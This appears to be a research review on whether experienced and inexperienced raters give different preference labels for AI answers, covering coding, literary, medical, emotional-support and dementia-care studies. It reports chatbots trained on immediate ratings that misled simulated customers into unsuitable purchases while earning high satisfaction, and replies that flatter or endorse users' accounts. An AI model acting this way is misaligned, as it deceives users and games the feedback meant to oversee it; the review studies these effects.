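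Some of the same researchers had seen a similar gap in an earlier project. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), 45 students used flashcards to learn vocabulary for a graduate admissions exam. If they got a word wrong, they saw and rated an AI-written memory aid, such as one linking "benevolent" to "benefit". If they got it right, they chose between two aids. The ratings and the choices favoured the same aid 67.5% of the time. But the ratings favoured the aid that led to faster learning only 50.7% of the time, and the choices did so 40.7% of the time. The last figure comes from 59 pairs, so it is not good evidence that students choose worse than chance. A student's rating of an aid also barely predicted how many attempts that student needed to learn the word (correlation −0.06).

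*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested more experienced people, in this case programmers. It gave 243 participants 35 minutes to complete short coding tasks, either alone or with help from one of seven AI models. Most participants were students, but only 35% had less than two years of professional programming experience. The researchers recorded how often participants accepted the model's code suggestions or copied code from its chat messages, as signs of preference.

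Programmers without AI help took 400 seconds per task on average. GPT-3.5 models saved them 78 seconds and CodeLlama-34b models saved 64, though the second figure was not statistically significant. Yet programmers accepted only 5% of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions, compared with 15% of GPT-3.5's and 9% of those from the smaller CodeLlama-7b, which saved no time. The gap between 5% and 9% could be chance, so programmers did not clearly prefer the worse model, but you could not tell from their choices that the larger one was better.

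The programmers had some reason to dislike CodeLlama-34b. Its chat version took about ten seconds to respond, twice as long as the others, and many users complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Programmers might also want things other than finishing quickly. Nobody compared two models directly, so this is weaker evidence about preference labels than the plan experiment. Still, it suggests that people who have done a task don't necessarily know which help makes it faster.

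Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Programmers kept suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. This pattern fits the time savings better than the acceptance rates do.

### Rating after the outcome is known

People who can't foresee how an answer will work out could rate it after finding out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, called hindsight feedback, in *RLHS*. Besides honest mistakes, they worried that raters who have to predict an outcome rely partly on the AI's answer, so training may reward the AI for making the outcome sound good.

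In their main simulation, a shopping chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. Only the chatbot can see the list of features, and the customer has one absolute requirement, such as a TV with 8K resolution. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, deciding what to buy and comparing the service from two chatbots. In one condition it gave its preference right after the decision, and in another it was first told whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons to train smaller models.

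A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If suitable TVs cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one would score 0.77.

One chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers scored −0.71 on average. Since the lowest possible score is −1, at least 71% of them must have bought something that lacked the required feature. Training on hindsight feedback lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the average score to 0.18. Simulations with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

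Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of five. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Training | First rating | Rating in hindsight | Average score | Share who regretted buying |
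|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward false claims, but weaker evidence about the effects of inexperience. The participants lacked a fact that the chatbot had, and years of buying TVs would not have taught them the resolution of a particular set. At most, an experienced buyer might have wondered why the cheapest set supposedly had 8K. But raters of the care plans can see all the relevant information, and an inexperienced rater lacks a sense of how the week will go.

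Liang and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much of the outcome a rater needs to see. It assumes that later consequences count for less, by a factor γ per step (a different γ from the one in item response theory), and that each step's value lies between a fixed minimum and maximum. If the rater sees *N* steps after using the output, the error in comparing two outputs is at most

γ^(N+1) × (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ)

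The rater can be wrong only about what they haven't seen yet, and this matters less the longer they wait. Suppose each day is worth between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so that an endless run of perfect days is worth 10. The error is at most 3.1 after ten days and 0.38 after thirty. The rater has to wait much longer if the future counts for more. If γ is 0.99, the same run is worth 100, and the error after thirty days could still be as large as 73. Advice about a slow disease like dementia may be closer to this second case.

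The theorem also assumes that raters judge correctly what they have seen. Seeing the outcome of one choice does not show how the alternatives would have turned out. In the simulation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended one for $950 as the only suitable model, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer had no reason to complain because the dishwasher had the racks they needed.

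Real users sometimes give feedback in hindsight, unprompted. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to study more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions got more approval than average. Approval was much lower than average when the conversation showed that the user had acted on such help against their own values, for example by sending an ex-partner a message Claude had drafted. But approval was still above average when users had come to believe something false and seemed to have acted on it.

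This is partly circular, because the classifier often identified harmful actions from users' expressions of regret. The data also can't show how the same users would have rated a different response. Still, the results fit the idea that people correct a rating in hindsight only when they notice something has gone wrong.

### What a trial of the care plans would involve

The experiments that measured success used short tasks, most of which a computer could check. The participants had usually done similar tasks before. No experiment of this kind seems to have covered care or household work.

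The experiment closest to everyday life is a trial by the UK AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships and the rest about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the advice. Their well-being had improved no more than that of people who had talked about hobbies. Participants did not choose between two pieces of advice, but about 95% of them returned for the follow-up, so researchers can find out what people did with an answer.

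A trial of the care plans could recruit families like the one in the example, with a working parent, school-age children and a grandmother with dementia. Each family would describe its coming weeks, and a model would write two plans. A nurse would remove anything dangerous. The parent would then say which plan they expected to work better, and so would two outside raters, one who had cared for someone with dementia and one who had not.

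The family would then follow one plan for a week and the other for the next, with a coin toss deciding the order. Unlike the trivia users, a family can try both plans, because living through one week doesn't give away the answer to the next. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as a good week. They might record missed medicines, late school pick-ups, the parent's sleep, the grandmother's distress and the day the family gave up on the plan.

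The main difficulty is that weeks vary for reasons unrelated to the plan, such as a child's fever. Suppose the better plan leads to the better week only 65% of the time. If experienced raters identify the better plan 80% of the time and inexperienced raters 62%, the experienced raters' choices will match the better week in about 59% of families, and the inexperienced raters' choices in about 54%. With one rater of each kind per family, the researchers would need about 1,150 families to detect that difference reliably. They could cut this to about 490 by trying out only the pairs of plans on which the two raters disagreed.

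Getting a large enough sample is a problem even for tasks that are easy to score. *StudentBench* (2026) compared 13 AI tutors by how much they improved students' performance on material from a graduate admissions exam. The comparison was inconclusive among the 285 students who started in the top quarter in maths.

If the experienced raters predicted the better week more often, developers would have a good reason to hire people like them. If both groups did little better than chance, as the users in the plan experiment did, hiring carers to read plans would not help much, and developers would learn more by asking families how the week went.

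## Experiments comparing experienced and inexperienced raters of the same text

Few trials track what happens when people use an answer, so most of the evidence about experience comes from cheaper studies that give the same texts to people with and without relevant experience and compare their judgements. The experienced group usually serves as the standard. Experienced people can be wrong too, but these studies can still show whether the two groups would give a developer different labels.

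These experiments can also help distinguish random error from shared bias. Suppose experienced raters choose one kind of text over another 75% of the time. If inexperienced raters notice the same things but make more random mistakes, they should choose it between 50% and 75% of the time. If they choose it only 40% of the time, they must be responding to something else, and adding more inexperienced raters won't bring the average above 50%.

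### Early results with crowd workers

The question became practical in the 2000s, when Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, made lay judgements cheap. In 2008, Snow and colleagues asked workers there to rate several things, including how much emotion news headlines expressed. On average, the combined ratings of four workers were as good as one expert's, which suggests that the workers' errors were mostly random.

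Inexperienced raters agreed less with experts on longer texts. In 2010, Gillick and Liu found that workers who scored computer-written summaries did not rank the summarisation systems as experts did. In 2021, Karpinska and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers to rate short stories one at a time. The teachers scored stories by people higher than stories by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but the workers did not. The workers often spent only seconds on each text, so the gap may partly reflect effort. Their judgements improved when they saw a human story and a machine story together. Also in 2021, Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators who marked the errors in machine translations ranked the systems quite differently from crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations.

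Many people who train reward models may not know these results. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) analysed citations in research on reward models and on metrics for evaluating AI text. Fewer than 10% were to work in the other field.

### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the largest recent comparison and concerns literary prose. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models did the same from identical instructions, which included 20 sample passages by each author. The researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors.

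The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They picked either the better-written passage or the one closer to the original author's style. No writer judged their own work.

| AI passages | Judged for | Trained writers who chose AI | General readers who chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from instructions | Quality | 27% | 57% |
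| Written from instructions | Style | 29% | 51% |
| Written after training on the author's books | Quality | 58% | 70% |
| Written after training on the author's books | Style | 74% | 80% |

The paper gives the results in the first two rows as odds ratios. Each ratio is the odds that the AI passage wins divided by the odds that the human passage wins. Since one is the inverse of the other, the ratio is the square of the odds that the AI passage wins. The trained writers' ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means that they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, not the 12% you would get by misreading 0.13 as ordinary odds.

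Random error alone cannot explain the quality result in the first row, because the general readers and the trained writers are on opposite sides of 50%. The general readers agreed very little with one another (kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers). Their choices varied widely but leaned slightly towards AI prose overall. Their 51% on style is what you would expect from people who mostly couldn't tell which passage was closer.

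Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons that the same trained writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. The lay judges often praised passages that flowed well, were organised or were easier to follow. One of them, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". The trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, particular images and what the syntax contributed, and they often independently picked out the same flaw, such as a passage that explained too much. The lay judges' preference for AI text was weaker in this smaller sample. A majority of them preferred the AI passage in 56% of 150 pairs, which could be chance, while a majority of trained writers preferred the human one in 83%.

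Clichés seem to account for a small part of the difference. The more strongly an AI-text detector identified a passage as machine-written, the less likely trained writers were to choose it, and Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute about 16% of that relationship to clichés. General readers hardly penalised such passages. After the models were trained on an author's books, the detector flagged 3% of their passages, down from 97%. The trained writers then preferred the AI passages too, and the gap between the groups on quality fell from about 30 percentage points to 12. Experience therefore made less difference once the text had fewer of the flaws that trained writers had learned to notice.

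The trained writers had both first-hand experience and credentials, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. They also earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The passages they judged were by people who had attended similar programmes. Some of their apparently better judgement may therefore be extra care or a taste shared through similar training. One trained writer who had picked an AI passage later admitted to "looking primarily for just readability", much like the lay judges.

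Whether the general readers' labels are worse depends on what they are used for. If a developer wants to know what book buyers will enjoy, a sample of ordinary readers is better evidence than 28 writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that in a blind quiz by the *New York Times*, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. But if a novelist wants a chapter edited, a model trained on general readers' labels may tend to remove whatever makes the writing unusual.

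### Recognising AI text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people whether news and magazine articles were by a person or an AI model. This question has a right answer, so taste is not an issue. Five of the nine participants often used AI for writing work such as editing. The other four never used it or used it only for other things. Each participant read 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, without being told which answers were right.

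The frequent users were correct about 95% of the time and the others about 52%, close to guessing. But the others were nearly as confident, averaging 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the frequent users. A developer who asked raters how sure they were would have learned little about which ones to trust.

The inexperienced readers' theories about AI text were often wrong. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words the models overused. They also suspected anything in a neutral tone, and expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse is true. If many readers share these theories, a larger panel will repeat their mistakes.

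The frequent users relied on different clues. One noticed the names in the articles, since 63% of those by GPT-4o mentioned an Emily or a Sarah. Another looked for quotations that did not sound like real speech. Because their mistakes differed, their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles over five rounds. In the fourth round, the articles came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that used more contractions and slang. One frequent user had learned to treat informality as a human trait, so they caught only 17% of the AI articles. In the fifth round, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, and the same user caught none. The other four outvoted this user almost every time.

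The study had only nine participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers noticed the pattern in one very accurate reader before looking for similar readers. But all four people they then recruited did similarly well, which is some evidence that the pattern was real. The frequent users may also have been better editors in general, which could have helped them.

This kind of experience is unusual because preference raters may gain it at work. Someone who reads AI answers all day will probably learn which phrases recur, but won't learn in the same way to notice when a household budget has left out the car insurance. Recognising AI text is also different from judging how good it is. In Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, professional editors often marked overlapping passages as poor but hardly agreed on which whole texts were "slop".

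### Emotional support

The clearest evidence about which qualities lay people can recognize comes from conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) drew 200 such conversations from four collections. Three experts rated every conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of crowd workers. The ratings covered 21 qualities, and the researchers measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa that gives larger disagreements more weight.

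| Quality of the response | Agreement between pairs of experts | Agreement between crowd and typical expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Is relevant | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Is fluent | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.20 |
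| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.12 |

The crowd agreed with the experts on warmth, relevance and fluency about as well as the experts agreed with one another. They did much worse at judging whether a response would make someone feel understood or brushed aside. These judgements require the rater to think about how the words would affect a particular person, which may explain the difference. The result for practical advice doesn't fit this explanation as well, since it should be easy to see whether somebody has given advice. Lack of effort or a different use of the scale may explain some of that gap. The comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the typical expert rating combines three people's ratings and is steadier than any one expert's.

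Across the 21 qualities, the median agreement between the crowd and the experts was 0.33, compared with 0.58 among the experts. Much of the difference looks like a bias that the crowd workers shared, since their average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21. In one conversation, a supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give people credit for meaning well.

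Neither averaging the crowd's ratings nor an hour of training, which workers for one of the four collections received, closed the gap between the crowd and the experts. But for one collection, the people who had shared their problems also rated the responses. On six of nine qualities, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median agreement of 0.33 compared with 0.11. The researchers warn that the crowd and the people who shared their problems may simply both tend to rate generously. Lay raters may still be the better choice for labels meant to predict how someone will feel when they read a reply, though nobody measured which replies helped people later.

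A reply can feel supportive while encouraging a mistaken view of events. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined this in nearly 9,000 replies by GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. It distinguished soothing the writer from endorsing their account of what had happened and who was to blame. For example, a reply can say it is natural to feel hurt without agreeing that the writer's sister meant to hurt them. The model wrote each reply in its default style, as a close friend or as a therapist. Replies in both roles were more soothing than the default replies. Those written as a friend also endorsed the writer's account more than the default did, while those written as a therapist endorsed it less and offered more alternative interpretations.

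Clinically trained raters could see this difference. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, though it correctly cleared 86% of the replies without any. Voting should have removed some of the random error, so lay raters probably shared many of the remaining misses. They also considered the friend and therapist personas about equally helpful and desirable. A company that asked them only which reply was better would therefore get little warning that one persona was more likely to take the user's side. Chi and colleagues did not test whether endorsement made anyone's situation worse.

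### Medical and wellbeing advice

Inexperience matters less when one answer is much better than the other. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about medicines. The beginner preferred the physicians' answer in 99% of cases, the advanced evaluator in 97% and the expert in all of them.

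The rater model from the theory section predicts this. If an inexperienced rater picks the better of two equally appealing answers 62% of the time when they differ in quality by one unit, the same rater will be right 92% of the time when they differ by five units and more than 99% of the time when they differ by ten. Preference raters often compare two outputs from the same AI model, which will usually differ less than a physician's answer and a chatbot's. Studies that compare human answers with AI answers may therefore understate how much inexperience harms ordinary preference work.

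The evaluators agreed much less about what was wrong with the answers. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers and the expert in 56%. In the physicians' answers, which were generally good, the beginner found errors in 6% and the expert in 17%. Experience mattered more for finding mistakes than for choosing the better answer. But error detection did not simply improve with each level of experience, since the advanced evaluator found errors in 33% of ChatGPT's answers, fewer than the beginner.

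In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, doctors and patients rated answers about inflammatory bowel disease written by doctors and by ChatGPT. Both groups rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete, and neither saw a difference in overall quality. But the doctors rated the doctor-written answers as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT's as more accurate. Random error by the patients would have produced a weaker version of the doctors' preference, not the opposite preference. The patients may have assumed that more complete answers were more accurate, though the ratings alone cannot confirm this.

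In *Large language model answers medical questions about standard pathology reports*, gastroenterologists and patients rated answers to six questions about pathology reports. Both groups were more satisfied with the AI's answers to three questions and less satisfied with its answers to a fourth.

Users and therapists also agreed in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paired therapists' answers to 90 real questions with answers by AI models. Both the 150 users and the 23 licensed therapists rated the AI answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive, all qualities that a reader can judge from the text. The researchers had also checked that none of the answers was harmful, which excluded the cases in which a therapist's training might matter most. Each participant rated answers to only three questions, so the therapists' results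 rest on a small sample.

People with experience of giving advice may also like polished AI answers. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others who regularly advise people to judge replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. These raters preferred replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the top-voted Reddit reply, and the preference was stronger when they considered long-term benefit. The study had no lay raters for comparison, but its result is a reason not to assume that every preference for AI advice comes from inexperience.

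It is less clear what lay people miss when advice is incomplete or impractical. The patients with bowel disease could tell which answer covered more, but they might not notice something missing from both. Similarly, a carer comparing two plans for a parent with dementia might not notice that neither covers what to do when the parent refuses to get dressed.

Some studies ask experts and lay people different questions about the same text. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same 90 answers to medical questions. The physicians' criteria included accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how much they trusted them. This design can show whether lay people put more trust in accurate answers, but not whether they would have spotted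 errors if asked to look for them.

The closest evidence on whether raters can judge if advice is feasible concerns technology-facilitated abuse, such as a partner tracking someone through their phone. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants rated how confident they felt about AI advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts had judged perfect and the rest. However, the experts judged only 22 answers perfect, and participants agreed poorly with one another, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. No study seems to have compared how lawyers and lay people judge the same AI legal advice.

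### What reward models learn from the labels

Differences between raters matter to a developer mainly if they change the model. A reward model can tolerate considerable random error in its training labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on a public collection of preference labels after randomly swapping some of the winners and losers. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average difference between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. For a larger model, the same drop required swapping 33%.

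The arithmetic of the reward-model formula suggests a similar figure. If people choose an answer with probability *p* and a share *s* of the labels is swapped, the probability in the data becomes

0.5 + (p − 0.5)(1 − 2s)

When a pair is close to 50–50, the gap between the two scores shrinks by nearly the same factor, 1 − 2s, so swapping a quarter of the labels would halve it. The ranking of the two answers stays the same until half the labels are swapped, when the labels contain no information about preference.

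In practice, random error may also make reward models' scores correlate more strongly with answer length. As the researchers swapped more labels, the correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. So inexperienced raters who made purely random mistakes could still leave a developer with a model that favours long answers, even if the raters had no such preference.

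Reward models can also rely on surface features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models tended to favour answers with features such as wordiness (an average correlation of 0.36 with their choices), while people slightly disfavoured them (−0.12). A reward model trained on lay labels could therefore disagree with experienced raters more than the lay raters did, and one trained on experienced raters' labels could pick up biases that those raters lack.

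The direct test would be to have experienced and inexperienced raters label the same pairs, train a reward model on each group's labels and compare the results. No one seems to have published this comparison, although suitable data exist. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of how to learn from the strength of people's preferences, uses the MultiPref dataset, which contains 10,461 pairs of AI answers. Each pair has two labels from ordinary crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The graduates may still lack first-hand experience of the task.

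*ResponseRank* tested its models against the majority of all four labels and left out ties. If both graduates preferred one answer and both crowd workers preferred the other, the vote would be tied, so the test would exclude the pairs on which the two groups disagreed most clearly. A comparison of experienced and inexperienced raters would need to keep those pairs and, where possible, find out which answer worked better in use.

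## Studies of caregivers, disabled people and other raters with lived experience

Many of the experienced raters in those comparisons were professionals, such as writers, physicians and therapists. People who have looked after a parent or lived with a disability may notice different things in an AI answer, and their knowledge can reasonably be considered expertise. It is harder to study because there is no certificate for it, so researchers have to ask people about their experiences, which they do not always do.

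### What carers tell one another

The advice carers give each other may show what an experienced carer would look for in an answer. In *One Question, Four Voices*, Ni, Park and colleagues (2026) took 85 questions that people caring for relatives with dementia had posted in 2023 on ALZConnected, an online forum. Every question had at least one reply from another carer. The researchers obtained three more answers to each question: one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from CareGPT, a system they built. CareGPT also uses GPT-4, but first looks up the four most similar discussions in a collection of over 50,000 forum posts. The researchers compared all the answers on 28 measures, including length, politeness, references to time and choice of topic.

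The carers wrote far more about what had happened to them and when. One carer recommended fitting door locks high up because it had been the only way they could sleep. Another asked whether the person posting had power of attorney over the relative's finances. Carers warned that legal guardianship is expensive and that relatives may contest it, and they recommended specialist lawyers. They also wrote about money, family tension and daily routines. The AI answers mostly gave general advice, such as talking to the doctor, contacting the Alzheimer's Association or considering respite care, often in a numbered list. The physicians wrote briefly about assessments, medication and referrals.

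Someone who scored these answers for useful information would probably have put the carers last. Llama 3.3, another AI model, rated the answers from 0 to 1 for concrete information and advice. The physicians averaged 0.93, both AI systems scored above 0.92 and the carers scored about 0.69. On a sample of 15 questions, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with those of three graduate-level coders experienced in analysing carers' conversations. The carers also scored lower on politeness and on how closely their replies matched the question. Their replies scored as harder to read on a standard formula, partly because they used forum abbreviations such as "DH" for "dear husband", which other carers on the forum would have understood easily.

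The scores may underrate the carers' replies, though. Ni and colleagues scored each reply separately and averaged the results for each question, but someone asking for help on a forum can read the whole thread. If five people each offer one useful tip, the average reply contains one tip but the thread contains five. The researchers had also told the physicians and the AI systems to be empathetic and accurate, whereas the carers wrote without instructions. A story about how a similar situation turned out may also help a reader, even if it contains no advice. The researchers did not ask the people who had posted the questions which replies they found useful.

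The study compared answers, so it cannot show how carers would have rated them, but it suggests what carers might think about as they read. A carer comparing the two care plans from the earlier example might wonder whether the mother can open the front door at night, or who is able to pay her bills, questions that might not occur to an inexperienced rater.

Two people checked the discussions CareGPT had retrieved for 15 questions. They considered 83% relevant and could see the influence of 82% in its answers. Yet its answers were almost indistinguishable from ChatGPT's on the 28 measures. Showing the model what carers had written did not make it answer as carers do. Training it on carers' preference labels might work better, since this would reward the answers carers choose, but Ni and colleagues did not try it.

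### Rating replies written for carers

Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*, did collect ratings. They took 5,000 messages from ALZConnected and from a Reddit forum about Alzheimer's disease, and had three fairly small AI models answer each message in six ways. Four of these were roles:

- Inform: explain what might be happening and why.
- Coach: say how urgent the problem is, name one thing to do now and add two or three steps for the next day or two.
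- Relate: respond as a compassionate peer who understands caring from the inside.
- Listen: reflect the carer's feelings and ask one open question, without giving advice.

For comparison, each model also gave a default reply with no assigned role and a reply that summarised reference material about dementia.

The researchers recruited 125 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants gave 1,113 ratings in all, scoring replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including helpfulness, trustworthiness and emotional support. They did not know which role the model was playing.

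Goel and colleagues measured risk with RubRIX, a rubric that clinicians helped design. It consists of yes-or-no questions about five kinds of problem: inattention to the carer's situation, stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement and overconfidence. The risk score is the share of questions for which a problem was found, averaged over the five kinds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano applied the rubric.

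The table gives risk scores for messages that sought both information and emotional support, which were the largest group. The overall ratings come from a smaller sample of all message types.

| Type of reply | GPT-4o-mini: risk | Rating | Llama-3.1-8B: risk | Rating | MedGemma-1.5-4b: risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.051 | 3.81 | 0.205 | 3.82 | 0.152 | 3.35 |
| Summary of references | 0.076 | 3.71 | 0.219 | 3.98 | 0.189 | 3.57 |
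| Inform | 0.069 | 3.59 | 0.148 | 3.92 | 0.095 | 3.64 |
| Coach | 0.110 | 3.71 | 0.150 | 3.86 | 0.244 | 3.65 |
| Relate | 0.072 | 3.65 | 0.097 | 3.64 | 0.133 | 3.31 |
| Listen | 0.097 | 3.43 | 0.083 | 3.11 | 0.274 | 2.65 |

Across the three models, participants rated Coach replies 3.94 on average for being helpful or actionable, and Listen replies 2.66. Goel and colleagues conclude that people often find directive and informative replies more helpful or trustworthy, even though these replies carry more risk.

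The figures support this only in part. Coach replies were riskier than default replies for two of the three models, but Inform replies were less risky than default replies for two. With GPT-4o-mini, participants rated Coach replies slightly below the default ones. With MedGemma, Listen replies did worst both in participants' ratings and on the rubric.

However, the ratings did not always match the risk scores. Participants rated MedGemma's Coach and Inform replies nearly the same, although the risk score for Coach was more than twice as high. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have had no reason to choose Inform, the safer role. With Llama, the two least risky kinds of reply received the lowest ratings and the riskiest kind received the highest.

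The researchers did not collect participants' caregiving history, so nobody knows which of them had experience of caring, and the results don't show that people without it fall for confident advice. Ni and colleagues cite an estimate that 11 million Americans, about 4% of adults, provide unpaid care at home to someone with dementia. If the participants were typical of American adults, about five of the 125 were providing such care at the time and some others had done so in the past, too few for a useful comparison.

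The rubric does not represent carers either. Clinicians helped to write it, an AI model applied it, and it counts problems without weighing how serious they are. A carer looking after a frightened parent at night may want to be told what to do and accept a reply that a clinician would call overconfident. But carers who have followed confident advice and seen it fail might be warier than the clinicians. The study is compatible with both possibilities.

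It would be fairly easy to test whether caregiving experience changes ratings, because Goel and colleagues have released the replies and their risk scores. Researchers could show the same replies to people who have cared for someone with dementia and people who have not. If ratings varied about as much as they did in this study, each group would need to give roughly 230 ratings for each type of reply to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a point. Goel and colleagues collected about 185 for each type.

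### Parents and specialists

*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (Kang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used lay raters who were known to have lived experience. Boys with hypospadias are born with the opening of the urethra in the wrong place and are treated with surgery. The raters were 36 parents of boys who were receiving care around the time of an operation at a hospital in Chengdu, China, and 23 specialists in children's surgery, urology and nursing. A separate group of 34 carers had picked the ten questions that mattered most to them from a list of 40.

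Five AI models answered the questions, and each participant ranked the five answers from best to worst without knowing which model had written each one. Both groups put Gemini-2.5-Pro first, DeepSeek second and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical model, last. The correlation between the two groups' overall rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.41 to 1.00, so the true agreement could be much weaker. With only five models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9.

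The groups seemed to differ about particular models. On the questions where a wrong answer could do the most harm, such as what to do if a child has trouble urinating after surgery, the specialists gave DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o the same median score, 3 out of 5, while the parents gave DeepSeek 4 and ChatGPT-4o 2. Both groups judged whether an answer was easy to understand and act on, but the specialists also judged things like medical quality and the reliability of sources, while the parents judged empathy and whether the answer addressed their concerns. The parents may therefore have scored ChatGPT-4o lower because of the criteria they were given rather than their lived experience.

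A safety audit is a more useful check on the parents' judgement. Eight clinicians looked for unsafe advice in all 50 answers, and the researchers scored the severity of each problem from one to three points.

| Model, in the parents' order of preference | Safety points (lower is safer) | Severe problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 14 | 0 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 33 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 2 |
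| OpenEvidence | 58 | 5 |

Parents ranked the models in roughly the order of their safety, although nobody had asked them about safety. They may have recognised bad advice, but they mostly explained their rankings by the level of detail and how easy the answers were to understand, and none of the reasons that Kang and colleagues list is accuracy. OpenEvidence, the least safe model, wrote in an academic style that both groups found hard to follow, so parents may have ranked it last only because it was the least readable.

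A better test would use a dangerous answer written in clear, friendly prose. For example, ChatGPT-4o gave advice that implied leaving a catheter in for about 24 weeks, when European guidelines describe a range from no time to a few weeks. A parent whose son had already recovered from the operation might have been more likely to notice this than a parent still waiting for a date, but Kang and colleagues did not compare parents at different stages. In the earlier study of bowel disease, where patients did rate accuracy, their view was the opposite of the doctors'.

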